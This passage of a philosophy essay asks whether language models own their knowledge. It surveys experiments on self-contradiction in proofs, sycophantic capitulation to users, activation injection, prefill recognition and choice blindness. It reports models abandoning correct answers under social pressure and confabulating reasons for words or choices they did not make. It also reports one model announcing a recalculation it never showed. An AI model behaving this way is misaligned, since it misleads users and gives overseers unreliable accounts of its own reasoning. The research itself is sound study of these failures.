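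Stuart allows that people sometimes learn something with hardly any effort, such as the meaning of a new road sign. He says this might be a "deviant" kind of understanding that deserves no praise and is of little interest to philosophers of science. But if a native speaker's grasp of her own language is deviant, then some deviant understanding is among the best there is. A model's grasp of Finnish might be the same kind.

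Stuart says an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them to be responsible. He follows what he describes as the majority view among philosophers of AI, that AI lacks this awareness and control, without trying to prove it. He adds that algorithms are sets of rules whose symbols are not connected to the world. He concludes that an AI system can't have pragmatic understanding by itself, though a laboratory that uses one can. For example, a team working with AlphaFold may understand protein folding by combining the program's abilities with the scientists' skills and responsibility.

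In a footnote, Stuart considers dropping the condition and defining understanding by abilities alone. He worries that calculators, telescopes and particle colliders would then count as understanding things, since their abilities far exceed ours. But a telescope has none of the abilities on Hills's list, so someone who requires a broad range of them can rule it out without appealing to praise.

Another reply is that responsibility is partly a social status, which other people can grant or withhold. Until reforms in the late nineteenth century, a married woman in England generally couldn't make a binding contract in her own name. The reforms changed her legal standing without changing her understanding of contracts. A nine-year-old who can do long division understands it, although no court would hold her responsible for a mistake in someone's accounts.

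In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts that standing of this kind is not an ability. Fenoglio builds on Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of one another's commitments. Having a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if you lose their trust. No test of behaviour could show that a model is in such a position, and making the model more capable would bring it no closer. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put AI systems in such a position.

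Suppose a parliament did this at midnight and set up a fund from which a model had to pay for its mistakes. If someone asked the model about the tides a minute before midnight and again a minute after, the same computation would produce both answers. It would be strange to say that only the second showed any understanding. Fenoglio might accept this result, because on this view understanding is a status that people confer on one another, and looking for it inside a machine is a category mistake. But people also use understanding to explain success, as with the harbour pilot, and a status that could change without affecting any answer can't do that.

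### Awareness of a thought as one's own

There is a plausible argument that understanding requires first-person awareness. When people notice that two statements contradict each other, they have to change their minds only if they believe both. So to keep their beliefs consistent, they must be able to recognise which beliefs are their own. Leighton similarly holds that taking responsibility for what one says requires awareness of oneself as a participant in a conversation.

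People with blindsight show what can happen when some of this awareness is missing. They have damage to a part of the brain that handles vision, and they say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet if someone asks them to guess where a light is in that area, they are often right. Without prompting, they make little use of the information. In Plato's terms, they possess the bird but can't catch it by themselves. But they may lack access to the information rather than a sense that it belongs to them, in which case the problem is one of integration.

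A symptom of schizophrenia called thought insertion separates understanding from a sense of ownership more clearly. The psychiatrist C. S. Mellor reported in 1970 on a woman who said that the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, came into her mind. She was aware of the thoughts but didn't experience them as her own. Patients like her can often report the content of an inserted thought, so they evidently understand it. A sense of ownership is therefore not necessary for understanding a thought, though its absence is very distressing and may make it harder to reason well.

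The claim that we understand a thought only if we also think of it as ours may also lead to a regress. We would have to understand the thought that it is ours, which would require a third thought, and so on. Plato's aviary runs into a similar problem. Theaetetus suggests that the aviary might contain pieces of ignorance as well as pieces of knowledge, so that a man who makes a mistake has caught the wrong sort of bird. Socrates objects that the man believes he has caught knowledge. To tell knowledge from ignorance, he would need more knowledge, about which birds are which, and perhaps a second aviary to keep it in, and so on without end.

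One way to stop the regress is to say that the awareness is part of having the thought, not another thought about it. The requirement then comes close to phenomenal consciousness, which seems necessary only for understanding some things, such as pain. We could also learn little from a language model's statements about itself, since it could describe a thought as its own without this awareness. Fenoglio makes a related point about commitments. Experiments have found that models have some limited ability to report on their own states, but giving an accurate report is not the same as being answerable for it.

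### Weights, conversation or character

For a model to own its knowledge, something has to be the owner. With people, the owner is rarely in doubt, because the same person learned the facts, makes the claims, takes the blame and is aware of her own thoughts. In a language model, different things may fill these roles.

The *weights* are the best candidate for integration, because they store what the model learned in training and the connections between its parts. But weights on a disk are like the aviary with nobody in it. They assert nothing, and they can be used to generate a defence of almost any position, depending on the user's prompt.

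A single *conversation*, in which the weights process one particular text, can make a claim, draw out its consequences and withdraw it, but what happens in it may not last. In another of Leighton's examples, a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then agrees and apologises when a user points out that the capital is Canberra. It may repeat the mistake in a new conversation, and Leighton concludes that it never really revised anything. That is a good argument against a lasting commitment, but a weaker one against understanding. A woman with severe amnesia can understand a friend's correction at noon and forget it by the evening. An agent with outside storage could also look up the correction next time.

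The third candidate is the *character* that developers train a model to adopt, such as Claude or ChatGPT. A character can have the same manner and opinions in millions of conversations, so it is the most natural holder of lasting commitments. It is a little like a public office, where new officials inherit their predecessors' promises. A company can replace the weights and keep the character, but the new weights may contain knowledge that the old ones lacked, which suggests that the knowledge doesn't belong to the character.

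A user can ask a model to role-play someone who believes the Earth is flat. To be convincing, the model has to anticipate the evidence from ships, eclipses and time zones and reply to it. It therefore has to draw on astronomy that the character rejects. Likewise, Sherlock Holmes's chemistry came from Arthur Conan Doyle, who had trained as a doctor.

None of the three is a good candidate for legal responsibility, at least for now. Keshet assigns it to the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the model.

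So no single part of a language model has ownership in all four senses. This counts against understanding only if understanding requires all four, and the historian, the native speaker and the woman with inserted thoughts suggest that it doesn't. Integration is the sense that remains, and we should look for it in the whole system that produces the answers, which is the weights together with the text they are processing.

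The Bun project shows why it is useful to specify what owns the knowledge. The copies of Claude that rejected code had the same weights and character as the copies that wrote it. If the weights or the character were the owner, the same owner would have both endorsed and rejected the code. It is more natural to say that one copy noticed a fault that another missed, as happens between colleagues with the same training.

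## Experiments on whether models stand by and recognise their own statements

One copy of Claude rejecting another copy's code is useful, but it is more worrying if a model rejects a step of its own reasoning when asked about it separately. A speaker who stands behind a claim should give compatible answers whenever the subject comes up, and researchers can count how often models fail to do this. They can also test whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, and whether it can tell its own words from words someone else inserted.

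### Obligations that an answer creates

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) measured whether models stand by what they assert. Like Brandom, they hold that an assertion creates obligations. A *positive* epistemic obligation requires a particular answer to another question. A model that has named Paris as the capital of France must answer "France" when asked whether Paris is in France, Portugal or Venezuela. A *negative* obligation rules an answer out. A model that has judged a proof to be wrong can't submit that proof as its own solution, but it may submit a different one. These obligations hold only if neither question supplies information that the other lacks, so a model that changes its mind because of new evidence hasn't broken any.

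They applied the idea to 300 logic problems. Each problem gives the model premises about abstract statements with names like A15 and A16, and the model has to derive a conclusion in a simple notation that a program can check. In one proof, GPT-5.2 had established "A16 or A15" and then wrote that A15 followed. When the researchers asked it separately whether A15 follows from "A16 or A15", it answered no and gave the counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. That answer created a negative obligation not to write the proof it had written.

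The researchers did this systematically for nine leading models. They took one faulty step from every proof with a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models rejected all of their own faulty steps. The models also rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

If *f* is the share of a model's proofs that its own separate judgements rule out, its epistemic stability index is

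1 − ln(1 + 5*f*) / ln 6

The index is 1 for a model that never contradicts itself and 0 for one that contradicts itself in every proof. Because of the logarithm, the first few contradictions lower the index more than later ones.

| Model | Self-contradicting proofs (of 300) | Share | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
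| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

Even GPT-5.2 has a 19% chance of contradicting itself in a given proof. Arkoudas and Batzoglou put the chance at nearly 40% because they read the index as a probability, but the logarithm in the index exaggerates small shares. The index is also strict, as Humanity's First Exam was, because a single bad line makes a whole proof count as a failure. Fewer than 1% of the lines in GPT-5.2's proofs contained a logical error, compared with about 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking also favours models that give up, because an empty proof, which o3 returned on some problems, can't contain a contradiction.

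The researchers argue that a competent mathematician wouldn't make such elementary errors, and that a beginner would make them consistently. In fact, competent mathematicians do drop minus signs, though they see the mistake at once when a colleague points to the line. The contrast with the beginner is still useful, because someone who makes the same error in every setting probably has a false belief, whereas someone who makes it only in the middle of a long task has failed to use something they know. These models evidently know what "or" means but don't always apply that knowledge in the proof they are writing, so it is imperfectly integrated. A model that can recognise its own bad steps can at least remove them if someone has it check each line. Stronger models have since replaced most or all of the nine.

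### Giving way to a user who objects

Standing by an earlier answer should be easier within a single conversation, because the answer is part of the model's input. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written earlier on instruction, and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, abandoned its correct answer 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 23.4% of the time, and Qwen3.5-35B had the lowest rate of the seven models, at 17.5%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the figures may not apply to models that work through a question before replying.

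In a second version, the researchers told the model that it had produced the argument itself in an earlier session, but not that it had been instructed to. All seven models then abandoned their original statements more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1's rate rose to 30.4%. With two conflicting statements of its own, the model became more likely to drop the one it had given freely.

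*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) seems to report the opposite. A model that could see its own first answer stuck to it more than it should have, but this bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The two findings are compatible if a model gives more weight to anything labelled "yours", whether that is its first answer or the argument against it. People also favour their own opinions, but this is different from being committed to a claim, which includes withdrawing it when someone refutes it.

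Counting changed answers can't measure commitment, because the count doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the two in about 760,000 short replayed conversations with eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from a user and a request to answer again. A control replay left out the user's line, so comparing the two replays measured the line's effect.

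Some of the questions were about whether an action in a short story was wrong. In one story, the narrator cleans an open wound by pouring water on it. Claude Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable in all 21 preliminary trials, but reversed its verdict when a user expressed a fairly confident opinion that it was wrong. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict on such questions. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. Across the models, susceptibility to a stated opposite view was almost unrelated to susceptibility to mild questioning.

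Other questions had a correct answer, which the model could find by tracking two counters through a series of rounds. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually recalculated. It showed written calculations in 15% of its control replies, but in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, and when it recalculated it usually ended up on the correct side. When the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, Sonnet gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one conversation, Haiku traced all 54 rounds and reached the correct side. When the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation but showed no calculations and gave a new value that was wrong.

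Sonnet 4.6 thus treated an objection as a reason to check, which is roughly what Brandom asks of someone who makes an assertion, while Haiku 4.5 treated it as a reason to agree. Two small open models behaved more like Haiku than Sonnet. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that pushback made them abandon right answers about 42% of the time but correct wrong ones only 12.5% to 14% of the time. Opus 5's steadiness is harder to interpret, because on a moral question with no agreed answer it could be conviction or a failure to consider what the user said.

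Huang and Zhang also tested something close to Socrates' claim that reasons tie opinions down. They replaced Sonnet 4.6's answer with a text of their own. Under pressure, the model gave up the answer in an extra 17% to 32% of replays if the text contained only a correct value and verdict, but in an extra 4% to 6% if it contained the whole derivation. The benefit of the correct derivation was unclear on a fresh set of problems. A derivation with a planted mistake also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when users questioned it. Reasons, good or bad, seem to help a model keep its answer, although Sonnet 4.6 still rejected the faulty derivation much more often than the correct one.

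### Whether models know what they know

A speaker has to know which claims are reliable to stand behind the right ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the probabilities large models assign to their answers are reasonably well calibrated when the questions are in a suitable format, so roughly 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct. The confidence that models state in words can be much less accurate. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence, many were badly overconfident.

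Models can also underestimate what is possible. On one of the logic problems, o3 wrote that a full proof would need several hundred lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one in fewer than 50. The researchers suggest that o3 couldn't tell whether a problem was hard for any solver or just for o3.

One reason for such errors may be that knowing something and knowing that one knows it depend on different parts of the network. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which the mechanism that registered whether a name was familiar appeared to work separately from those that retrieved facts about the person. Such a model could treat a name as familiar and still be unable to state any correct facts about the person.

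Self-knowledge also requires distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) found in *Belief in the Machine* that models of the time had trouble with this. If a user said they believed that cracking their knuckles caused arthritis, then asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o might answer that it was impossible to tell. The test was about users' beliefs, but a model that loses track of a false belief stated one sentence earlier is unlikely to keep good track of its own beliefs.

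### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey's experiments at Anthropic test whether a model can recognise a statement as its own. In one, he showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually said that it was an accident.

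Claude Opus 4.1 could have recognised that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and noticing that the word was unrelated, or by consulting a trace of what it had been about to say. To find out which it did, Lindsey altered the trace. He recorded the network's activity when someone asked it about bread, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a vector for the concept. He replayed the conversation and added this vector to the activity on the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The model then disowned the word less often. It sometimes claimed to have meant it and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

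He repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and added two controls. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right concept after the word had appeared. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with its own earlier activity.

In a more direct test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 reported the thought and correctly named it about 20% of the time. It did so before the injected word appeared in its reply, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

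G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". Afterwards the model correctly reported that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a conversation in which the user had asked about haggis. The answer stayed the same, but the model now accepted the opening as its own. They could also make it disown a topic it had chosen freely. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when asked who wrote the answer.

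Models often don't mention that their output has been altered unless someone asks. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) swapped words in the output of 19 models. Measured surprise rose in every model, but the share of replies that flagged a problem ranged from 1% to 46%. In some replies, the model explained the swapped-in word as a typo or as its own playful choice. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) questioned Claude Opus 4.5 directly. It recognised between 9% and 35% of inserted answers that went against its preferences, and never disowned an answer it had given.

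### Recognising a thought or noticing something odd

Other researchers have reproduced the detection of injected thoughts but interpret it more cautiously. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen and Llama. At the most favourable point in the network, Qwen noticed an injection in 54% of its intelligible replies and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice that something has affected them and then invent a cause.

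Some of the reports may also come from a general tendency to say yes. With a thought injected, Qwen agreed in 29% of replies at one setting that it could feel its hands. It reported an injected thought more often than this at the same setting, so the tendency explains only part of the result.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activity and no manipulation, the models couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

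This criticism has less force against the bread experiment. If the model had only a general sense that something was odd, an injection should have made it more suspicious of the word, but injecting the matching concept made it less suspicious. Singh and colleagues' second objection does apply. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a limit, and its reports might be accurate even though nothing in the program represented its own states as states. The bread experiment shows that a model can use a trace of its own earlier activity to judge whether a word was its own, but not that the model is aware of the trace as its own.

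### Defending a choice one never made

Opus 4.1 was wrong to accept "bread", because Lindsey had chosen the word. People make a very similar mistake. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. They missed most of the swaps and defended the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Like the confabulation of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, it isn't evidence that people don't understand the options they are choosing between.

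*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version of Johansson's experiment in which researchers calmly told each of fifteen models that it had chosen an option it had actually rejected. Six models almost always corrected the error. Others often accepted it, especially if their original preference had been weak. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 1.5% of the time when its first reply had included its reasons, but 51.7% when it had stated only the choice. Johansson's participants had to rely on memory, whereas the models' first answers were still in the conversation.

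Models that had reliably corrected a calmly stated error about their choices gave up the same preferences under slight social pressure. They could evidently find out what they had chosen, so a model can recognise its own choice and still fail to stand by it, as a person may remember what she said but pretend otherwise to avoid an argument.

Sometimes a model has no earlier choice to recognise. If a user asks it to pick a number secretly and it writes nothing down, there may be no particular number anywhere in the system. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that two models could retrieve a secret choice in all 160 cases when the researchers had put one in their context. But when the choice came from random sampling, the models' later explanations followed whichever option had come up. The reason given in such an explanation need not have played any part in the choice,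 even if it sounds like a report of why the model chose.

### Responsibility and the feeling of ownership

The proof and pushback experiments are relevant to integration and commitment, and the bread experiment to first-person awareness, at least insofar as that involves having information about oneself. Better results in such experiments would not establish responsibility because, as Fenoglio argues, no behavioural test can show that a speaker is answerable to other people.

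These experiments can't test for the feeling that a thought is one's own, for a different reason. In one trial, Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey could verify the injection and that the model had named the thought correctly, but he warns that the rest of the description may be embellishment. The woman with inserted thoughts could say what they were, so she lacked something beyond the information these experiments measure. Her psychiatrist could reasonably believe her description of what was missing, but a model could produce a similar description without feeling anything.
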